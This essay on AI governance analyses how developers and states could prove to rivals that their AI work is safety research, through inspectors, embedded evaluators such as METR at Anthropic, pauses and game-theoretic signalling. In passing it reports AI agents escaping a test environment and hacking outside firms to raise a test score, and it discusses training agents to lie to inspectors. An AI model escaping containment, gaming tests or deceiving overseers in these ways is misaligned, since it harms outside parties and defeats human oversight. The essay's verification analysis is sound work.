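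Real employees don't decide independently whether to talk. A deceiver would choose loyal people for the hidden project, and in some countries talking to a foreigner about it could mean prison. An informant may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so a tip is most useful when inspectors can check it, as they could with Pasechnik's account of the Soviet institutes.

Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of leaking. If five people and a large number of AI agents could do the work of 200 people, the chance of a leak would fall from 87% to about 5%. Inspectors could question the agents or read their transcripts, but the sender trains the agents and stores the transcripts, so it could train the agents to lie or alter the transcripts.

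A sender could make its claim more credible by letting inspectors interview its staff in private and releasing the staff from their confidentiality agreements for those interviews. An honest sender would risk some trade secrets and a few unfair complaints, while a deceptive one would have to rely on everyone who knew about the deception to keep quiet.

### Why one clean site does not clear another

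Access mainly supports the claim that the disclosed work is safety research. It is much weaker evidence that no undisclosed capability research exists, because inspectors see only the places they enter.

Suppose a rival is 30% confident that the sender is honest, and thinks that four in ten deceivers would cheat at the declared site and the rest elsewhere. Even if inspectors at the declared site miss nothing, a clean report raises the rival's confidence only to 42%. Once deceivers know which site the inspectors will visit, they will all cheat elsewhere, and a clean report would leave the rival's confidence at 30%.

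Inspectors might still find traces of an undeclared site. If results from that site are used at the declared laboratory, inspectors may notice a model that is better than its recorded training can explain, or code that nobody in the building wrote. A careful deceiver could prevent this by keeping the two sites completely separate, but it would then need two sets of experts and could not use the hidden results in its public work. To rule out an undeclared site, the rival needs some count of the chips the sender could have put there.

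The same gap exists inside a company, where an evaluator embedded in a safety team may never meet the people who train the next model. Even an evaluator with full access to a private laboratory learns nothing about a government one.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's relationship with Anthropic, which grew over about a year, is the nearest thing to a real example. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. In a later review, of the February 2026 risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, a small error that readers of the summary could not have found.

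Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

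Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Letting such an unflattering verdict through is some evidence of good faith, since a company trying to deceive would have been tempted to block it. But a rival can give this only limited weight, because it would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

METR had far more access for the assessment that followed in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models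 for the work.

METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

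Its companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A rival without access to more than the public text would have had a more reassuring picture than the company had.

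The two exercises came out very differently when it was time to publish.

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could misaligned models cause catastrophic harm? | How much is AI accelerating research at Anthropic? |
| Access | The internal risk report | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
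| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evidence missing from the November assessment includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a commercial example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. METR could share less of what it learned with the public in November than in October, even though it had learned more.

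The November access also had limits that would matter to a rival. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion. That check came closest to answering the question a suspicious rival would ask. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of sorting projects that serve both purposes, but the question is still open.

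METR, an outside organization, tested unreleased internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and could read the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the rest of the report.

Preparing for inspectors can also help a sender discover its own omissions. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and had found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A sender can therefore give inspectors an incomplete answer in good faith, and a rival that finds the gap may well call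 it a lie.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years to read them all. Inspectors at a frontier laboratory would therefore have to use AI to read its records, and a rival would hardly want to use the sender's AI.

### Who counts as independent

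On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Amodei had proposed such arrangements in September as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

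In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The November assessment disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

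METR's willingness to publish such facts and its critical findings count in its favour. So does its reliance on donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking an awkward question, whereas METR itself noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

A foreign government would have further doubts. METR belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. Those ties may reassure officials in Washington, but officials in Beijing would be more likely to see an American organisation vouching for an American company.

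### When competitors test each other

Competing companies have tried a more limited kind of access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's already released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

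The exercise had some value because a rival examined each company's models. But both companies tested products that any customer could use, so neither gave up much secrecy, and a deceptive company could have taken part just as easily. In 2026 they came close to a further testing agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A rival would learn more from such tests if they covered models still in development, but each company also has the most to lose by sharing those.

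The companies have similar fears about embedded evaluators. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Both companies had said in September that evaluators should be free of editorial control. Another source told Reuters that what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers its crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

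Each precaution limits what evaluators can learn. An employee who is there to guard trade secrets will also discourage colleagues from telling the evaluators anything awkward. Keeping evaluators to one laboratory prevents leaks, but an evaluator who has seen only one can't easily tell whether the share of its work devoted to safety is unusual.

None of these cases involved a rival state. An American company can sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets, and a competitor that steals them is still subject to American law. Neither protection would help much against a foreign intelligence service. If companies redact most of the important evidence to keep it from each other, they will probably want to hide even more from a rival government.

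### Proving more while showing less

Inspectors need a claim they could find to be false. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. "Our programme is safety research" is also hard to verify or refute. An inspector could more easily test the claim "The projects on this list used at least 80% of the chip-hours at this site in March", given agreed rules on what may go on the list.

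In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims of this sort. They divide the ways of checking such claims into oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. Embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight and chip monitoring under infrastructure, while proof would suit a sender that wants to establish a fact without opening its files. Some methods are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues think it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept.

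Managed access is an older way to reduce the trade-off. When inspectors demand to see a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and have the inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. An AI laboratory could similarly show how much compute an experiment used and what question it addressed, but withhold the details of the method.

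A host's right to withhold material from inspectors needs tight limits. Suppose 2% of a laboratory's logged experiments are disguised capability research, and inspectors ask to see 100 at random. If the host must show them all, the inspectors have an 87% chance of seeing at least one disguised experiment. If the host may withhold any five, it can hide every disguised experiment in the sample about 98% of the time. So the host would have to account for whatever it withheld in some other way, perhaps by showing it to a neutral expert.

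A more ambitious idea is an inspection tool that returns only yes or no. Nuclear researchers have built detectors that measure radiation from a warhead in a closed container, hide the readings and show inspectors a green or red light. For AI, two governments could install an agreed model on a sealed computer and use it to analyze a laboratory's complete logs. The model would output only whether at least 95% of the compute had gone to safety research, and the governments would then wipe the computer.

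Both sides would have to trust the tool. The sender might fear that it stored the logs, and the rival might fear that somebody had rigged it to confirm the sender's claim. They could examine it together and test it by adding known capability experiments to a sample log. They would also have to word the question to allow for errors. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of safety experiments as capability research, a log of 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms. Asking whether the log contained any capability research would therefore fail almost every honest laboratory.

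Even single-word answers can reveal a secret if the rival may ask enough questions. Suppose the sender's best model scored between 0 and 1,000 on some test. The rival could ask whether the score is above 500, then whether it is above 250 or 750, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would fix the score to within about a point. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often either could ask them.

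## Would forgoing capability gains convince a rival?

A sender could forgo some capability gains instead of showing a rival its work. A deceiver should lose more by turning down power than an honest sender would. But people use words like "pause" and "restraint" for giving up very different things.

### Four kinds of restraint

A developer can delay a model's release, restrict who may use it, decline to train it, or give up the means to train it.

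| Act | What the sender keeps | What a deceiver gives up | How fast it could reverse course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | The finished model, for its own use | Some revenue | At once |
| Restricting who may use a model | The model and its income from approved users | Less revenue | At once |
| Not training a model | Chips, staff and ideas | The model, until training resumes | Days to restart, months to finish |
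| Giving up the means to train | Staff and ideas | This model and later ones, until it rebuilds | Months or years |

Delays and restrictions cost the sender revenue, but the sender keeps the capability. Suppose a six-month delay costs an honest sender and a deceiver 12 each in lost sales. Serving fewer customers also frees chips, which the deceiver could use for secret capability research worth 8 to it. The deceiver would then lose only 4 while the honest sender lost 12, but a costly signal must cost the deceiver more. A very long delay would eventually hurt any company that funds training from sales, but it would barely affect a state laboratory.

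Stopping training and the research behind it, by contrast, could distinguish an honest sender from a deceiver. In the earlier example, each month of lead was worth 2 to an honest sender and 8 to a deceiver. If the rival kept working during a seven-month stop, the honest sender would lose 14 and the deceiver would lose 56. Being believed was worth 30 to the honest sender and 50 to the deceiver, so only the honest sender would stop for that long.

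### Releases that developers held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become hugely popular. By waiting, Anthropic gave up an early start in what became an enormous market. It kept the model for its own use throughout, however, so the delay was better evidence that Anthropic did not want to start a race for customers than that it would stop making models more capable.

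In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic lost some sales as a result, and criminals found it harder to misuse the model, but a foreign government would care more about who still had such models. That June, CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. CFR also said the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Officials in Beijing would see that American spies could apparently still use a capability they had been denied.

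According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic completely suspended those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with the export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Obeying an order reveals little about a company's aims, because a company that was lying about its aims would obey too.

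The orders are better evidence about the American government. A post by Chinese state television had demanded that Washington first prove any AI rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has mostly met this demand, partly because it restricted American models while leaving Chinese ones alone. But the restrictions applied to release, so American companies still had the models.

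### The gain that nobody saw

A rival cannot easily tell whether the sender gave up a capability gain or could not have achieved it. A laboratory that trains no new model may be holding back, or it may have run out of chips, money or ideas.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He said the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An outsider cannot rule out that late chips or a technical problem would have delayed the run anyway.

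Accidental delays make postponing a run a much weaker signal. In an earlier example, a signal that 80% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers would send raised a rival's confidence from 30% to 77%. Suppose postponing a run is such a signal, but half of the remaining deceivers have a run delayed by accident and claim they postponed it deliberately. The share of deceivers announcing a postponement then rises to 55%, and the rival's confidence reaches only 38%.

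The sender could reduce this doubt by giving its schedule to a neutral party before it decides to wait. Embedded evaluators could then confirm that the chips, data and code were ready on the planned date.

### Making the sacrifice visible

A rival would learn more from a sacrifice that it could observe for itself. The table uses the same value of 8 for each month of a deceiver's lead and assumes that replacing sold chips takes nine months.

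| What the rival sees | What it costs a deceiver | How a deceiver could reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre halts and its power use collapses | 8 for each month of lead lost | Rent chips elsewhere, or halt a site that already lacked power |
| Chips sit idle under seal | 8 a month, until it breaks the seal | Offer its oldest chips |
| The sender sells its chips | 72 | Sell to a friendly buyer that rents them back |
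| The sender withdraws a product while competitors sell theirs | Revenue and customers, but no capability | Go on using the model in private |

Selling chips is the most convincing of these because the sender can't undo it quickly. An honest sender would lose 18 but gain 30 from being believed. The rival would have to check who bought the chips, since a sale to another laboratory in the same country might move the capability research without reducing it.

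Withdrawing a product is the easiest sacrifice to confirm, because any customer can see that it is gone. The withdrawal is good evidence that a company will put something ahead of profit. But a rival state mostly doubts whether the company, or its government, will give up power.

### Promises to pause, and their revision

Much of the restraint developers have offered consists of promises about what they would do later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop development if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. According to the blog Live in the Future, version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026 with non-binding public goals and a promise of transparency. Anthropic's stated reason was that a unilateral pause would only let less careful competitors take the lead.

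That June, Anthropic proposed that laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to verification. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that, according to Anthropic, a laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

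These revisions make sense if a lone pause achieves little. But the promises were weak signals from the start, because each company could rewrite its own promise before it took effect, and no outsider could penalise the company. A clause that depends on competitors' behaviour also gives a deceiver a ready excuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

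Companies' record on easier promises is mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public information to score 16 companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise, especially on security, where publishing details could help a thief. But a rival has only the same public evidence, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety gives it another reason for doubt. None of the eight commitments required a company to forgo capabilities, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would do so.

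In September 2026 six AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company trying to deceive a rival could sign such an accord without changing its plans.

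### The calls to pace development

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training briefly in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed hacking by its own models the same month. Both companies had largely restarted training once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. A deceiver would also stop a model that had escaped its control, because a deceiver wants a powerful system that obeys it.

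On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down before those tools existed, so the signatories gave up almost nothing by signing. The letter could still matter to a rival if it leads to working verification methods.

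In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

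That is a sensible way to persuade Americans, but China can observe no sacrifice in a plan designed to preserve the American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the proposal came from the company then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader has the least to lose if everyone slows down together, so its support is weak evidence of restraint, however sincere Amodei may be.

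### What Anthropic's delays give up

In November Amodei announced a second measure alongside the pretraining delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. The essay recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The last column converts the estimates into a deceiver's loss, at a rate of 8 a month.

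| Measure | Median delay in the model | Loss to a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Under 1 |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 to 7.5 |
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | About 16 to 40 |

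Every figure is below the 50 that a deceiver would gain from being believed. Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low, and the others are midpoints of wide ranges. A simpler calculation also gives a loss below 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost control, which makes 84 days of waiting in total, or a loss of about 22.

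*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate does not contradict this, because a company that releases a product six weeks late can lose many customers while its researchers lose only a few days, since their other experiments continue. A rival should look at the lost research time.

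The waiting period is also a weak signal because it bans the new model only from capability research. Anthropic can still use the model for safety research, so a rival has to trust the "safety" label it doubts. A ban on all internal research would be easier to check, though it would also stop honest safety teams from using the model. Amodo's list of claims that verification could cover includes which model a set of chips is running for internal AI research. With that check, outsiders could confirm that a new model had not run on those chips without judging what the work was for.

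### The antitrust suit

If the companies slowed down together, each could give up more capability without falling behind the others, but they might be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

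Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written in an essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the response as acceptance, but does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

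If a company's promise is clear enough for a rival to rely on, a plaintiff may be able to quote it in a lawsuit. This legal risk falls on honest and deceptive companies alike, so it doesn't help a rival tell them apart, and it may discourage honest ones from making specific commitments. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A government could avoid the problem by ordering all its companies to slow down, which would also give a foreign rival better evidence of the government's intentions.

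### Handing the lead to a less careful rival

The main objection to stopping alone is that others will carry on. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not. Alexander (2026) makes a version of this argument about companies in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). If nobody can arrange a global pause, Alexander would rather have the companies most concerned about safety build as large a lead as possible, then pause together for as long as it lasted. They would use the time to make their most advanced systems safe, and release them just before less careful companies caught up.

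A plan to race ahead now and pause later might be the best one available in a race that nobody can stop, but it can't reassure a rival while the race lasts. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that the plan is equivalent to openly racing to dominate, since in both cases a group convinced of its own goodness accelerates to get ahead of everyone else. Honest and deceptive developers would act alike until the promised pause, when their lead would be largest and the rival would have the least power to respond.

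Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a unilateral pause need not be permanent. A developer would halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too, and move staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if the pause did not lead others to stop. Lifland similarly proposes that the United States pause at once to show China that it is serious, try to negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail.

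A time limit reduces what an honest sender risks. If it fears its rival enough to value each month of lead at 5, it would lose 10 by stopping for two months without a response, compared with 40 over eight months. A deceiver would lose only 16 in two months, less than the 50 it stands to gain, so it would make the same offer, and the rival should not treat a first pause as proof of honesty. If the rival also stops and the pause continues, the deceiver gives up another 8 each month by not pulling ahead. After eight months it has given up 64, more than it stood to gain. The rival's trust can therefore grow as the pause goes on, provided it can see that the sender has really stopped.

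An American slowdown might also reduce the US lead by less than the objection assumes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If China's delay were a third as long as America's, a six-month pause would shorten the US lead by only four months. That makes restraint safer for an honest sender but also easier for a deceiver to bear, so a pause meant to deter a deceiver would have to last more than nine months instead of just over six.

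Conditional pauses are still difficult to carry out. Irving concedes that they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies rarely do. A rival laboratory may say it has stopped training but keep testing algorithms, and the first company must then decide whether that counts as a pause. It would help if both sides agreed in advance on a condition they can both observe, such as having an equal number of recent chips under seal by a fixed date, and agreed that training resumes if either side fails to meet it.

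## Can a signal bind a sender that may soon be far stronger?

A rival can watch a pause while it lasts, but the third part of the claim concerns what the sender will do afterwards. A government that promises never to use its safety results against a rival may become too strong within a few years for the rival to hold it to that promise. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines a promise not to threaten other states' survival, which raises the same difficulty. That promise would have to hold even if AI gave the sender a decisive strategic advantage, the power to get its way in every field and keep that power indefinitely.

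A safety research claim promises more than the rival's survival, because a sender could gain a serious advantage over a rival without endangering that survival. Patell and Guest also assume that the sender will have powerful AI, whereas an honest safety programme does no hidden capability research and so should end up less far ahead. In both cases, the rival has to decide now whether to trust the sender, but the sender will keep or break its promise later, when the rival may be unable to respond.

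A company's promise would also have to bind its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Power changes, and so do leaders

Patell and Guest describe two reasons, one of which they call the power shift problem, why a signal sent today may be weak evidence of how a state will behave once it is far stronger. A state that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently once they can't, and a penalty that looks heavy now may matter little to it later. If a government pledges assets worth 1% of its country's annual output, and AI makes that output ten times larger, the pledge shrinks to 0.1% of output.

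Yoder argues that rising powers are the hardest to believe, because a hostile state that is still weak has two motives for cooperating. Stronger states could punish it for misbehaving, and good conduct lets it keep growing in peace. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved in much the same way. The United States therefore hedged, which was competitive but fell well short of war.

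A rising power's threat to fight for something is fairly believable, unlike its reassurances, because it will only become more willing to fight as it gets stronger. Declining states are easier to read, according to Yoder, because they probably showed what they wanted when they were strongest. In AI, the rising power could be a leader that is pulling away or a follower that is catching up, and either would have trouble reassuring its rival.

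The type shift problem, which Rosato also raised, is that leaders and their aims can change. Patell and Guest suspect that an adversary would expect the sender's aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence about how someone would use it. They suggest that continuing diplomacy could help because each round gives the rival new evidence about the sender's current aims, though diplomacy is still mostly cheap talk.

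### A game that ends in dominance

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling games to this problem. The sender is either restrained or aggressive, and only the sender knows which. It chooses a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. Each side loses *c* in a war. If there is no war, the sender becomes dominant and decides whether to use its dominance against the rival. A restrained sender gains nothing by doing so, while an aggressive one gains *V*. The rival would lose more from the sender's dominance than from a war, so it will fight if it is sure the sender would use that dominance.

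Suppose the value of dominance, *V*, is 100 and the cost of war, *c*, is 20. A restrained sender will pay up to 20 for a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive sender will pay up to 120, because it avoids the war and also gains dominance. Neither sunk nor installment costs can therefore separate the two.

Tying hands is different because the sender incurs a penalty, *m*, only if it uses its dominance. But in the simplest version of the game, no value of *m* makes the two types act differently. An aggressive sender can always send the signal, keep its promise and end up with 0 rather than lose 20 in a war.

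Patell and Guest then add a loss, *r*, that an aggressive sender expects if it does not use its dominance, perhaps because the rival would catch up and threaten it. The table shows an aggressive sender's payoffs when *r* is 30.

| Penalty *m* | Refuse to signal, and face war | Signal, then use dominance | Signal, then leave it unused | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 20 | −30 | Signal and break the promise |
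| 110 | −20 | −10 | −30 | Signal and break the promise |
| 120 | −20 | −20 | −30 | Refusing is no worse than cheating |
| 140 | −20 | −40 | −30 | Refuse to signal |

The types separate only if *m* is at least *V* + *c*, which is 120 here, and *r* is at least *c*. The second condition holds only for a sender that would rather fight a war now than hold great power and not use it. There can't be many such states, and when the signal exposes one, the result is war.

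A penalty can also protect the rival without revealing anything about the sender. If *r* is 10 and *m* is 120, an aggressive sender does best to send the signal and then keep its promise, at a loss of 10. The rival is safe, though it never learns that the sender was aggressive. If *r* is zero, a penalty of 100 is enough. For a promise about future conduct, this protection is as good as separation and depends less on the sender's psychology, but the penalty must be as large as everything the sender could gain from dominance.

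A penalty large enough to distinguish restrained governments from aggressive ones can still fail if the leader changes. Suppose a restrained government accepts a penalty of 120, and an aggressive one replaces it after the country becomes dominant. War is no longer the alternative. Even with the penalty, the new government loses only 20 by using its power, compared with 30 by leaving it unused, so it breaks the promise. Deterring it would require a penalty of at least 130.

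If the penalty would not restrain an aggressive successor, the rival has to consider how likely one is. Patell and Guest show that the rival will fight if the chance that a restrained sender turns aggressive exceeds *c*, the harm from war, divided by what the rival would lose to an aggressive sender. If those values are 20 and 200, the limit is 10%. A 3% chance of such a change each year would add up to 14% over five years. They also apply this limit when the penalty outweighs the gain from dominance, but a leader who turned aggressive would still hold back in that case, unless they wanted dominance too much for the penalty to deter them or found a way to avoid the penalty.

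Ordinary political penalties are probably far too small to bind a state that may soon be dominant. When a state breaks its word, other governments punish it by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state may not need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a government might prefer prospering through innovation to ruling over a resentful world. Yoder cites Fearon's own doubt that leaders can tie their hands against unknown adversaries in the distant future.

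### Why Kydd's gestures stop working

Kydd proved that a gesture of the right size always exists, which seems to conflict with Patell and Guest's finding that no sunk cost works. Part of the explanation is that a hostile player in Kydd's game gives up more by cooperating than a benign one does, whereas Patell and Guest's sunk cost is the same for both.

The rest of the explanation is the size of the later stakes. When trust was one third and both rounds had equal stakes (α = 1), a hostile player in Kydd's model did best by defecting at once. If the later stakes grow tenfold while the gesture stays the same, α falls to 0.1. As long as benign players still trusted the gesture, a hostile player would then do better to copy it and cheat later, with an expected payoff of 0.63 compared with 0.07 for defecting at once.

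Kydd's theorem still holds, because a gesture almost seven times as large would again deter hostile players. But two governments may have nothing that valuable to risk before powerful AI exists. Kydd's game also lets a benign player that has recognised its partner as hostile protect itself by defecting in the second round, a defence the rival in Patell and Guest's game lacks once the sender is dominant.

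Yoder and Haynes point to later models in which a sender can still reassure a rival while power is shifting. Judging by the arithmetic, a sender should probably make new and larger gestures as its AI systems improve, and the rival should give less weight to old ones. Even a pause that meant a lot in 2026 may count for little once AI can do most research on its own.

### Chips held abroad as a pledge

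Escrow would give the rival something firmer than reputation to rely on, but someone has to decide when to return the assets. If the sender gets them back on a fixed date, an aggressive sender can wait until then and break its promise the next day.

Patell and Guest suggest a pledge that never has to end. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. It would keep most of the benefit of owning the chips as long as it kept its promise, but the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.

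In Patell and Guest's model, a pledge restrains an aggressive sender only if losing it would hurt the sender at least as much as dominance would help. A pledge that large may be politically impossible, and it would have to grow with the economy to remain effective. Patell and Guest also mention pledging prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful.

An aggressive sender might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so that the sender would have to strike two places at once. The sender could also undermine the pledge without force, by building enough new data centres at home that it no longer needed the chips abroad. It would then lose much less by breaking its promise than the rival thought. The pledge therefore depends on the same count of chips that a compute cap requires.

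A fixed-term pledge could still be useful if the term began when AI reached an agreed level of ability and lasted several years. That would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate a settlement before the pledge ran out.

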